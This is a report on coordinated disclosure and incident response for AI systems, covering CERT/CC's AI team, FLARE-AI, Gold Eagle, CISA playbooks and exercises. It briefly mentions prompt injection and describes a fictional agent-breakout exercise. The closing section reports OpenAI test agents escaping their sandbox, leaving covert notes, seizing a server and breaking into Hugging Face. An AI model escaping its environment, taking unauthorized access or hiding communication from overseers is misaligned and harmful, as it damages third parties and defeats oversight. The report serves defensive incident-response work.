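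Later measurements support the board's pessimism, although none covers every copy in use. In late 2023 the security company Veracode scanned more than 38,000 applications and found versions vulnerable to Log4Shell itself in 2.8 percent of them. Sonatype, which runs the library that Google had studied, reported in 2024 that 13 percent of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Not every download ends up in an installed program, and some may have been for testing, but the figure suggests that programmers were still building the flaw into software almost three years after the repair, probably because old instructions for assembling programs still specified the old version.

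### Reaching people and repairing machines

A small staff can contact the people who can produce or coordinate a remedy. For Slammer, that meant one company; for the DNS flaw, about 150 makers; and for Conficker's new version, about 110 registries. At an hour per registry, one person could contact all 110 in under three weeks. The working group didn't have phone numbers for the owners of five million infected computers. Even with the numbers, calling each owner for five minutes would have taken about 417,000 hours, or roughly 200 years of full-time work for one person.

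Adoption also depends on decisions that a response team can't make for people. An administrator has to know that she has the faulty software, find a time when she can take it offline, and accept the risk that the patch will break something. A better contact network may warn her sooner, but the flaw that Slammer exploited had been public for six months. Automatic updates are more promising because they remove most of these decisions, though they don't reach every computer. When Microsoft released a tool in January 2009 to remove the early versions of Conficker, many of the computers that most needed it weren't getting updates and so didn't receive it.

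The response teams' purpose is to prevent harm, and the number of unpatched machines is arguably a poor measure of harm. During Slammer, blocking port 1434 got networks working again while the servers were still infected. Older versions of Conficker stayed on millions of computers for years, but its author made very little use of them. The review board found less exploitation of Log4Shell than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw.

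This reply seems right for Conficker, where the March mistakes give some idea of what would have happened without the blocking. It is weaker for Log4Shell. The board admitted that nobody collects reliable figures on how often attackers use a flaw, and companies had also worked frantically on their own systems that December, so it's hard to say how much coordination helped. Blocking also contained Conficker without removing it, so someone had to check the list of names every day for as long as the infected machines were running. Piscitello called the containment "temporary." By the time The Rendon Group completed its report, some countries' registries had said they would stop blocking names for the newer version.

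## CERT/CC takes on flaws in AI systems

An AI model can spread through other companies' products much as Log4j did. A startup may adapt a free model into a medical assistant, and a hospital may buy the assistant without knowing which model it uses. If the model has a flaw, somebody has to work out who should fix it and who else to warn. CERT/CC now takes reports of such flaws, and the SEI has had a team for them since 2023. AI tools have also become good at finding flaws in ordinary software, which adds to CERT/CC's older work.

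### The AI Security Incident Response Team

In 2021, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) raised the question of what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers, in a set of slides titled *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*. By the summer of 2023, SEI staff were seeing more attacks on AI systems and more attacks that used AI, and they decided the subject needed its own team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) began partial operations in August 2023 and was fully running by October.

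The public announcement followed in November, soon after President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for new security response capabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes a team that responds to attacks on AI systems, coordinates the repair of vulnerabilities in them and researches both. The SEI leads the team and calls on experts from across the university. This resembles DARPA's 1988 plan, in which a small center coordinated specialists who worked elsewhere. People who find a flaw in an AI system report it through the same form that CERT/CC already used for other software.

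AISIRT in principle covers everything from shopping sites to power grids, but its leaders said it focused on systems that matter to defense and national security organizations.

Those leaders, Gregory Touhill and Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI, presented their first lessons in May 2024 at the RSA Conference, a large computer security meeting in San Francisco. McIlvenny said that the vulnerabilities they had seen were "really cyber vulnerabilities" and that many established procedures still worked, according to Security Management's *Meeting the AI Moment* (2024). But the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and good tools for finding the flaws didn't exist yet. She expected that at least 20 percent of the team's structure would need to change. Neither of these accounts gives the number of cases the team had handled, so it's hard to tell how much experience the lessons were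 based on.

McIlvenny's remark makes more sense given that she used "vulnerability" to cover both ordinary software flaws in AI products and weaknesses peculiar to machine learning. One example at the conference concerned the small programs that run AI models on graphics chips. Some leak memory, and an attacker can read sensitive information from what they leave behind. This kind of flaw suits CERT/CC's routine well, because a known company wrote the program and can patch it.

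### Flaws that don't fit the routine

In August 2024 Allen Householder, McIlvenny and seven colleagues at the SEI published *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues cite it and two other works for the view that AI-specific vulnerabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary ones. That is a much stronger claim than McIlvenny had made in May. Bieringer and colleagues go further and argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail."

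Bieringer and colleagues would rather collect reports of which weaknesses attackers actually use than catalog vulnerabilities, partly because it's unclear what should count as a vulnerability. Attackers can alter an input so that a model misreads it, and this works on nearly every kind of model, so a catalog entry saying that a particular model is open to such attacks would tell people very little.

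The severity of a flaw also depends on where the model is used. An attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green matters a great deal in a self-driving car and hardly at all in a supermarket checkout that recognizes apples. The severity of a library flaw listed in a CVE entry similarly depends on how the library is used, but a general-purpose model has many more possible uses than most libraries.

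Some people want to report problems that involve no attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "flaw" for conditions that allow a violation of a written or implicit policy about a system's safety, security or unwanted effects. By this definition, a medical assistant that recommends a dangerous dose has a flaw even if nobody tricked it. CERT/CC's usual definition of a vulnerability, which concerns breaches of security policy, doesn't obviously cover that case.

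### Who owns the flaw, and who can reproduce it

Suppose the medical assistant starts revealing patients' records. The cause might be in the data that trained the original model, in the startup's own training, or in ordinary code around the model. Engineers can usually trace a software flaw to a particular part of a program, but Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove what caused a model's behavior. They also cite research showing that people in companies tend to treat security as another team's responsibility, which is easier when nobody can establish the cause.

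They suggest that companies list the exact version of every model and dataset they build on in an AI bill of materials. The lack of such a list was a large part of the trouble with Log4j. With a list, the startup's customers could at least find out that they had a product based on the flawed model. They would still have to test it, since the startup's training might have removed the flaw or made it worse.

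The same flaw can also appear in models that share no components. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that when one general-purpose system is vulnerable to a kind of flaw, others often are too. This is more like the 2008 DNS flaw, which was in a design many makers had used. A bill of materials doesn't help here, so somebody has to contact every developer whose model might behave the same way. Stanford CRFM proposes a disclosure coordination center to do this.

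Developers normally want to reproduce a flaw before fixing it. They told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version the person reporting the flaw used, how they accessed it, and where they were, because laws differ between countries. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms have space only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

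Outsiders have a harder time, because companies usually keep their models and training data secret. Bieringer and colleagues propose a way around this. Suppose a certain string of text makes a company's model repeat private training data. Investigators could work out why, then demonstrate the same failure on a public model with harmless data. Other developers could test their own models without seeing the first one, and an independent organization would confirm that the demonstration matched the original incident. The proposal is sensible, but it only works if the investigators identify the cause correctly. Otherwise, other developers will test for the wrong thing and may conclude that their models are safe.

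AI agents make this harder because their behavior depends on their tools and past actions. Researchers have demonstrated a worm that spreads between agents through malicious text. To reproduce an infection, an investigator would need to recreate the agents' environment as well as the models. Bieringer and colleagues knew of no reporting procedure that recorded all these details.

### A flaw reported in 2022 that nobody could patch

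Models are harder to repair than ordinary software because attackers can often choose among dozens or hundreds of ways to construct a harmful input. Blocking one may leave most of the others working.

In an early case of disclosure, the AI security company Preamble privately told OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about what people now call prompt injection. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* reports that there was no quick or easy fix for GPT-3, the affected model, and that the vulnerability was still there months later. This is the company's own account, but it is easy to believe because prompt injection has persisted since then.

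The first steps of this response went well. Preamble found the flaw and reached the one company that could change the model. But there was no fix that a deadline could have sped up. Under CERT/CC's usual 45 days, the flaw would have become public on 17 June, when attackers could still have used it. Even so, publication might have helped people building products on GPT-3. They would have learned not to trust it with passwords or let it send email by itself, and they could have acted without waiting for OpenAI.

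Developers now treat prompt attacks as a permanent category of problem. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google divides these attacks into four types and accepts reports of three through its vulnerability program.

For flaws with no clean fix, Bieringer and colleagues suggest "disclosure datasets." Organizations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which developers would use in their next round of training and testing. Batches would also save effort, because a company's engineers, lawyers and press staff may all have to agree on how to respond to an ordinary vulnerability, and they can't do that separately for each of a thousand harmful prompts. But an attack found just after one batch goes out may have to wait for the next.

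"Doomed to fail" still seems too strong a judgment on the whole field. Mindgard, a company that looks for vulnerabilities in AI products, keeps a public tally, *Disclosures*, which lists 156 reports it has made to 24 companies since mid-2025. The companies accepted 132 of them as valid and have patched 98 of those, or about 74 percent. These are Mindgard's own counts, and a patch may not fully resolve a flaw. But one of the listed flaws is in Nvidia's software for running language models, and CERT/CC has dealt with flaws in that sort of software for decades.

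McIlvenny and Bieringer's group therefore disagree less than they seem to. The old routine works for most of the software around a model but works badly for behavior the model learned in training. A product can have both kinds of flaw, so it makes sense for the same team to receive and sort the reports.

### FLARE-AI: one report for several developers

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), described the reporting of harm from AI as ad hoc, with no structured process. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that little had improved. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer had heard of CERT/CC or CISA. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. There was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably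 had the same flaw.

The forms also differed a lot in length, as this selection from Longpre and colleagues shows.

| Form | Systems it covers | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's vulnerability form | OpenAI's own | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 |

A short form is easy to fill in but may not give a developer enough detail to reproduce the flaw, while a long form covers everything the developer needs but people may not finish it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that somebody who wants to warn a dozen organizations could spend a day or more on forms. Many people will presumably write to only one company.

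The same group released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 to reduce this work. Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes several companies' assistants reveal other users' conversations, and she goes to the FLARE-AI website to report it. The first three questions on the site are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the site directs her to the proper authorities and doesn't take the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

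Her other answers determine which further questions she sees. She names the affected models, and the site suggests which developers, response teams and incident databases to notify. She can add or remove recipients, or download the report and send it herself. The site doesn't keep a copy. It produces the report in a standard machine-readable format, so no one has to retype it.

One possible recipient is VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, where CERT/CC manages its disclosure cases. Greg Strom, an SEI engineer, helped connect the two. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC and AISIRT staff review reports that arrive in VINCE. If they take the case, they arrange disclosure with the developers and with the companies that have built the models into their products. They can also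 assign the flaw a CVE number and publish a note about it.

This last stage matters because sending a report to many people doesn't coordinate them. Somebody at CERT/CC would still have to get the developers to agree on a single date, as the makers of DNS software did in 2008. A reporter who selects both the developers and a public incident database as recipients should probably check first when the database will publish the report.

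FLARE-AI is promising, but it's too early to say how much time it saves. At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether people report more flaws or developers deal with them sooner. The tool mainly shortens the time needed to contact developers, and it may help with diagnosis by collecting details they usually have to ask for. Developers still have to find remedies for flaws such as prompt injection, however good the report is.

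### Gold Eagle and the flaws that AI finds

AI also lets people find flaws in ordinary software faster. A person who examines a program for a week may find one or two, while someone with a strong AI model can examine many programs at once and report whatever the model finds, including false alarms and flaws others have already reported.

There is no good count of how many vulnerabilities AI has found. The CVE program recorded 67,000 entries of all kinds in 2026 by 18 September, or about 257 a day. At that pace, the year's total would be roughly 94,000. People found many of these flaws without AI, and an entry doesn't mean that the flaw is dangerous. But a maker has to assess each flaw, and administrators may have to patch it.

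On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to work with AI developers and the operators of critical infrastructure to set up a clearinghouse for such flaws. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Companies take part voluntarily. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the participants include developers of open-source models, although the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, didn't name them.

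Gold Eagle is meant to save effort both in finding flaws and in sorting through them. Cybersecurity Dive describes the program's goal as spreading out the search, so that ten companies don't all point their AI tools at the same software while nobody checks another piece. Once the flaws are reported, Gold Eagle's software checks whether they are real, merges duplicates and helps rank the rest.

The government then discloses the flaws through VINCE, which was already CISA's main tool for coordinated disclosure, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' analyses. This was a practical choice because makers that had handled earlier cases there would recognize the sender and know what to do, while a new federal system would have had to earn that trust. The SEI also helped build the platform that takes in reports for the clearinghouse, according to The Record, so it was involved in both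 the intake of reports and the disclosure of flaws.

CISA doesn't want Gold Eagle to replace the older channels. People should still report ordinary vulnerabilities directly to VINCE, and companies under attack should use the usual incident-reporting channels. GovCIO describes the clearinghouse as a way to speed up the first triage of reports.

Companies may hesitate to join if sharing information could get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some kinds of sharing, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The lawyers writing on Mondaq advised companies to check whether they could get similar protection by contract.

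### Can makers keep up?

Even with faster triage, a software maker can fall behind if it has too few engineers to fix the flaws reported to it. Suppose a small company can fix ten flaws a week and used to receive eight reports a week. If AI tools double the reports to 16, the backlog grows by six a week and reaches 312 after a year. If four of the 16 are duplicates and Gold Eagle removes them, the backlog still grows by two a week, or 104 a year.

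Ranking the reports would help with the rest. If the company always fixes the most dangerous flaws first, the 104 left over at the end of the year will be the least dangerous, provided the ranking is right. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat conference in August. CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used suggests that this is feasible. It has just over 1,600 entries from all years, compared with the 67,000 flaws published in less than nine months of 2026. However, the catalog can't include flaws used only in attacks that nobody noticed, and a flaw that looks harmless may later become useful to an attacker.

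Federal agencies have had difficulty patching even the 1,600 flaws in that catalog and have missed some of the required deadlines, according to Krell, a security specialist, in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. He expects the clearinghouse to improve checking and ranking, but says that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that repairs require. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt is a little more hopeful. He argues that analysts can spend the time they save on duplicate scans fixing flaws.

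Ollmann's argument works best where the same people scan for flaws and patch them. At a large company, an analyst who stops scanning may well be able to help with a patch. The volunteers who maintain a free component like Log4j receive more reports too, but they may never have scanned anything and so would save no time.

AI may also speed up the repairs. Some companies already sell tools that propose a fix for each flaw they find, and the Linux Foundation is working with industry to use AI to secure important open-source software. If these fixes are good, a maintainer can check patches instead of writing them, which could be much quicker. The hospitals that use her software would still have to install the patches.

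## Playbooks and tabletop exercises for AI incidents

A warning does no good if nobody at the company that receives it knows what to do. If an AI agent starts misbehaving, the engineer on duty has to know whether she may switch it off without permission, and whom to call if it has already damaged another company's computers. A playbook answers such questions in advance for one kind of incident. In a tabletop exercise, people test those answers by talking through their decisions in a simulated incident, without touching live systems.

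### CISA's exercises and its playbook

In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held its first tabletop exercise on AI with private companies. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), in which companies and government agencies work together on cyber defense, ran the exercise. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated cyberattack that involved an AI-enabled system.

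The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* are mostly about sharing information. CISA wanted to find out what companies, federal agencies and foreign partners could usefully tell one another during an AI incident. It also wanted to see how companies would handle an incident that unfolds in several stages, and where their plans needed work.

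The exercise covered fewer kinds of incident than its name suggests. Under the definition SecurityWeek quotes, an incident must endanger the AI system, another system it enables or creates, or information stored on any of these. It must also disrupt the system's behavior enough to require intervention. An attack that makes a customer-service assistant leak records easily fits this definition, but an agent breaking into a stranger's server may not, because the agent neither enabled nor created that server.

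A second exercise later that year tested a draft playbook. This time the participants included AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure who were already building AI into their work, so the people who would have to use the playbook could criticize it before it was published. CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. In it, CISA asks companies to voluntarily share information when they find an attack on an AI system or a vulnerability in one, and describes what it may do with that information.

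This playbook mainly helps with contact, one of the six steps of a response. It doesn't explain how a company can contain its own model, so the engineer responding to an incident would need another document for that.

Participants from other countries joined the exercises, which gave them a chance to meet the people they might one day have to call. But the exercises were American, so a foreign official could take part without finding out whether her own national team can reach an AI company at night.

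### A federal agency with an untested plan

On 30 June 2024 a serious flaw became public in GeoServer, a program for publishing maps. Eleven days later intruders used it to break into a server at an unnamed large federal agency (CISA, 2025). On 15 July the agency's security software detected one of their tools, but nobody noticed the alert. The intruders used the same flaw to break into a second map server on 24 July, and also reached a web server and a database server. The agency discovered them on 31 July, when the software flagged a suspicious file on the database server.

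The agency used its own tools to contain the intrusion, then asked CISA to check whether the intruders had left themselves a way back in. Its response plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders. The agency could not give CISA remote access to the system that collected its logs, so at first CISA's analysts could not review everything they needed to. CISA also wanted to install its own monitoring software, and the agency had to take the request to the board that approves changes to its computers.

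CISA thinks the agency could have discovered both obstacles in a tabletop exercise, and reports that the agency had not tested its plan for a long time. This seems plausible, since somebody playing CISA would ask for the logs, the person who runs the log system would say she couldn't grant access, and the group would find the problem in the first half hour. The board could then agree on an emergency rule before a real incident.

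The exercise would have shortened only the end of the incident, though. The intruders had been inside for 20 days before the agency noticed them, and 16 of those days came after the missed alert. CISA doesn't report how long the access problems lasted, but the agency had already contained the intrusion by then, so they mostly slowed diagnosis. An exercise also wouldn't have patched the map servers. (The agency was still within the federal deadline for doing so when the second break-in happened.)

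### CISA's own leaked keys

Less than a year after publishing this advice, CISA had its own incident. A contractor had copied internal CISA code to a personal account on the code-sharing site GitHub and left it public for almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the files included administrator credentials for three servers in Amazon's government cloud and unencrypted passwords for dozens of internal systems.

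GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked secrets, found the files. Its automated system had sent nine warning emails by 13 May, without result, according to its report *How We Got a CISA GitHub Leak Taken Down in 26 Hours* (2026). KrebsOnSecurity reports that GitGuardian researcher Guillaume Valadon said CISA had ignored the emails. But GitGuardian's own report and Security Management's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from Own Data Breach* both say the emails went to the person who uploaded the files, so CISA may never have seen them.

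On 14 May Valadon's team reported the leak through CERT/CC's portal, the obvious choice for anyone familiar with coordinated disclosure. By the next morning they had received only an automatic acknowledgment. CISA later explained that the portal is for vulnerabilities that affect the wider community, and admitted that it had not clearly defined a channel for reports about CISA itself. GitGuardian had also been trying personal contacts. With a weekend coming, it asked Brian Krebs, the journalist who runs KrebsOnSecurity, to pass the warning to people he knew at the agency.

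| Stage | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The files stayed public until GitGuardian found them | Almost six months |
| Contact | GitGuardian tried to reach a person at CISA | About 24 hours from the portal report |
| First containment | The files went offline | 2 to 8 hours after direct contact |
| Repair | CISA invalidated the cloud keys and many other secrets | More than 48 hours after Krebs's alert |

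The containment time is a range because GitGuardian's account is inconsistent. GitGuardian gives a total of 26 hours, which puts the takedown about two hours after it reached CISA. But it also gives the takedown time as 6 p.m. Eastern, which would be eight hours after contact and nearly 32 hours after the first report.

CISA had a playbook for cybersecurity incidents, but it didn't cover leaks through GitHub or cloud services, so staff had to spend time early in the response writing one that did. GitGuardian (2026) lists questions that such a playbook should answer, including who revokes the keys, who talks to GitHub, and who checks the history of the files as well as the current versions. The history is easy to forget in a hurry, but GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file, so a deleted password can still be readable there.

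A better playbook would probably have saved some time at the beginning, although CISA doesn't estimate how much. It might have helped less with replacing the keys, which took longer than everything else after the first contact. CISA blames that delay on the complexity of its systems and their connections with federal and industry partners. Even if a playbook names the person who replaces the keys, that person still has to find every program that uses the old ones.

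A tabletop exercise might have missed this problem too. An engineer would say that her team replaces the keys, and the discussion would move on. She would have to try the job to learn that it takes more than two days. GitGuardian therefore advises organizations to test replacing keys before an incident forces them to.

The delay seems to have done little harm this time. CISA concluded from its logs that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments and that no customer or mission data was exposed. A senator still asked the agency for a classified briefing on the leak, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Details Lessons Learned From GitHub Credentials Leak*.

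### What goes into an AI playbook

The most detailed public template is in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organization OASIS Open. Each playbook starts with a description of one kind of incident and the alerts or complaints that would reveal it. It then gives criteria for judging the incident's severity, a checklist for containing it, and technical steps for removing the cause and restoring the system. It also includes messages that managers have already approved for staff and the public, so that nobody has to negotiate the wording during the emergency.

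CoSAI also provides a sample table of who does what, which organizations are supposed to adapt.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineers | Lawyers | Press staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Do the work | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable, and do the work | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Do the work | Consulted | Informed |
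| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Do the work |
| Write the review | Accountable | Do the work | Consulted | Consulted |

Filling in such a table shows an organization where its own rules cause delays. In this table, for instance, the engineers consult the lawyers before taking a model offline. If the lawyers don't answer their phones at night, the model may keep running until morning. The organization could let the engineers act first in an emergency and consult afterward, but it has to write this down, or a cautious engineer will wait for the lawyers.

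Everyone in the table also works for the same organization. CoSAI does separate the duties of companies that provide AI models from those of companies that use them, but a playbook needs names and phone numbers for both the provider and the user, because a hospital can't repair the model inside its medical assistant.

The right containment step depends on how the system works. If somebody has planted a malicious document in the collection an assistant uses to answer questions, staff can quarantine the suspect documents. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, they can reset its memory. For an agent, CoSAI advises disabling its tools.

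Some of these steps destroy evidence. The planted instruction that explains an attack may survive only in the assistant's memory, and a reset would erase it. CoSAI therefore advises making copies before containment, including copies of the model. Investigators also need the original outputs, because a model may respond differently when they give it the same input again. Keeping everything would take too much storage, so CoSAI suggests deciding during system design which records to keep.

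CoSAI advises organizations to keep playbooks for unintentional problems such as bias, but all six of its sample playbooks concern attacks. Unintentional failures may well be more common. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) is a presentation for In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. It describes an analysis of 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021. About 95 percent were unintentional, meaning no attacker was involved, so an organization that prepared only for attacks would have been ready for about eight of them. News reports are not a random sample, and the figures predate the spread of chatbots and agents, so the share today could be quite different.

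Brennen recommends a simpler measure, a short-term containment plan that every AI system should have before anyone uses it. AI systems are so complicated that people can need weeks to work out why one failed, and the plan covers what to do with the system in the meantime. Suppose an AI system at a water plant recommends a dangerous dose of chlorine. Under the plan, human operators might take over dosing at once while engineers spend three weeks looking for the cause. Protecting people then doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. This works only if the plant still has operators on shift who know how to set the dose by hand.

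Brennen's 2024 guidebook for In-Q-Tel lists nine topics that an organization's AI incident policy should address. Several, such as who makes decisions and who is accountable, overlap with CoSAI's table. Others are easier to overlook, including how to reproduce a reported failure, how to record who has handled the evidence, and when to watch an incident instead of stopping it.

In-Q-Tel also runs a 60-minute role-playing exercise. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are relying on it to judge a video that could have grave geopolitical consequences. There has been no attack, and there is no server to disconnect. The players have to decide how far to trust the tool, and whom to tell about its bias, before anyone can find out whether the bias affected its assessment of the video.

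### A worked example: an agent in somebody else's server

The following exercise is an illustration with fictional companies, although AI agents under test did break into outside companies in 2026.

An AI developer is testing how well its new model finds security flaws. Over a weekend, 40 agents running the model try to break into practice servers, and the developer believes none of them can reach the internet. At 1:55 a.m. on Saturday, one agent gets out through a badly configured server, finds a payroll company's password in public code, and uses it to log in.

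Eight people take part. Five play their own roles at the developer: the engineer on call, the head of security (who acts as incident commander), a lawyer, a press officer and the executive in charge of research. Two people from another firm play the payroll company's security staff, and an official from the national team plays its duty officer. The payroll players sit in a separate room. Like a real victim, they know only that somebody has used one of their passwords. A facilitator announces each event and skips the quiet periods, so the session takes about three hours.

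| Time | Event | Decision it forces | Who must be reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | An alert shows one agent sending traffic outside the test | Stop the agent, or watch it to learn what it is doing | The engineer on call |
| 2:25 a.m. | Logs show the agent inside the payroll company's server. Nobody has checked the other 39 | Stop one agent, or stop all 40 and lose the weekend's results | The head of security and the research executive |
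| 2:40 a.m. | The engineer learns that shutting down the test machines deletes the agents' files | Copy the files first, or shut down immediately | Whoever runs the test machines |
| 3:00 a.m. | The payroll company's website lists only a sales address, and its phone plays a recording | Whom else to ask for help, and how much to tell them | The national team's duty officer |
| 5:00 a.m. | The payroll company's security chief calls. She suspects a criminal and plans to wipe the server within an hour | Whether to send her the agent's logs before a lawyer reads them | The lawyer and the security chief |
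| 7:30 a.m. | The logs show that the agent copied payroll files to a third company's storage service | Whom to warn, and whether to search the records of earlier tests | The storage company and the national team |
| 10:00 a.m. | A reporter calls both companies | Who answers, and whether the companies compare facts first | Press staff at both companies |
| 2:00 p.m. | The research team asks to restart the tests before Monday | What has to change first, and who signs the approval | The head of security and the research executive |

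Some of these decisions are easier if people have thought about them beforehand. At 2:10 the engineer can cut the test off from the network. This keeps the agents from doing further damage outside and leaves their files intact, which also deals with the problem at 2:40. Leaving the agents connected to watch them would put a stranger at risk, whereas watching an intruder can make sense when he is on your own network. The playbook should therefore let the engineer cut the connection without asking anyone.

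The 5:00 call is harder. The security chief needs to know which account the agent used, when it logged in and what it copied. The lawyer will want to read the full logs first, because they may contain the developer's trade secrets or the payroll company's customer data. But he could have agreed months ago to let engineers send victims a short list of accounts, times and network addresses right away. The engineers should also ask the security chief to copy her server before she wipes it, since each company has only part of the evidence.

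Participants should actually make the phone calls, using the numbers in the playbook. If somebody only says "I'd call the national team," the group will move on without discovering that the number is two years out of date. If participants reach the payroll company early, perhaps because the duty officer knows somebody there, the facilitator brings the 5:00 event forward.

An observer times how long the players take to cut off the agents, then to reach someone at the payroll company who can act, and finally to give that person the name of the compromised account. Suppose these steps take 35, 120 and 45 minutes, one after another. The payroll company can't disable the right account until 200 minutes after the alert. If the observer's notes show that the engineer spent 25 minutes getting permission and the group spent 100 minutes looking for a working phone number, a better playbook could cut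 the total to 75 minutes. The observer should also record how many contact details failed, and ask an engineer who wasn't there to reconstruct the break-in from the saved files.

Repeating the same exercise would be a poor test of the new playbook, because everyone would remember what happens at 2:40. A fairer second test would start with the payroll company. Its staff would notice the login first and have to find out who was behind it, while the developer's players would not know that anything had gone wrong.

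### Do exercises improve real responses?

The two CISA cases are good evidence that untested plans can fail, but they don't show that organizations that hold exercises respond better. CISA was at the federal agency because intruders had broken in. An agency that had rehearsed and dealt with its intruders quickly would have had less need to ask for help and might never have appeared in an advisory. Other organizations may have rehearsed diligently and still responded badly. CISA's judgment that an exercise could have exposed the access problems is plausible, but nobody can rerun the incident to check it.

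The sponsors of AI exercises have not filled this gap. CISA's description of the 2024 exercises lists objectives but no timings, such as how long participants took to agree on what to share. Brennen's presentation includes no before-and-after results for In-Q-Tel's role-playing sessions.

Comparing organizations that hold exercises with those that don't would be hard to interpret, because the ones that do, like those with good contacts, probably already have more money and better staff. Choosing at random which agencies hold an exercise this year would solve that problem, but serious incidents are so rare that researchers might wait years for results. They could get an answer sooner by sending every agency a harmless test report without warning and timing the reply. GitGuardian's report to CISA, which took about a day to reach a person, was in effect a test of this kind.

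Even with weak evidence, a short exercise is probably worth holding because it takes little effort. The one above would take 24 hours of the players' time, plus preparation. Finding one wrong phone number in advance could save hours during a real incident.

A more serious objection is that people rehearse the incident they expect. CISA had a playbook for cybersecurity incidents and had organized exercises for others, but it had no procedure for the kind of leak it then suffered. CoSAI's October 2025 list of AI incidents included agents that take unexpected actions, but its example was an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks." A team that took its scenarios from that list would have had little reason to rehearse a break-in at another company.

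But much of what a team practices is useful in incidents it didn't foresee. The outside responders at the federal agency would have needed access to the logs whether the intruders had come in through a map server or a stolen laptop. The authority to switch a system off and an up-to-date list of phone numbers are just as widely useful. The steps for removing a password from GitHub's history apply only to that kind of leak, so they belong in a playbook, and practicing them won't help much with other incidents.

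CoSAI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter with a different type of scenario each time. Its framework lists 20 types of incident, so a team would need five years to rehearse each one once, and new types would appear in the meantime. Varying what goes wrong with the response may be more useful. For example, the incident commander could be on a plane, or the AI agent involved could have gained access to the chat system the team planned to use.

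## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and late notifications

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download. Nobody had told them to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and they escaped the test environment through flaws in an internal server that was only supposed to supply them with software packages. Hugging Face detected the intruders and cleaned up its systems within days, but it couldn't tell whose agents they were. OpenAI could have identified them from its own records, but it took nine days to connect the intrusion to its test.

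OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face, and the two companies were in touch about the break-in before either knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The case is therefore a good test of how much contact between companies helps by itself.

### Two weeks of warning

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the most detailed account of the response. It traces the trouble to May, when agents stuck on impossible tasks began leaving notes for one another on the package server. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of these notes and some internet access the agents weren't supposed to have. But in early July, the leaders of incident response had still not recognized the importance of the notes.

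On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many channels on a network to see which are open. The on-call responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server to pass messages to one another and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt one. Tests of this kind resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the public internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

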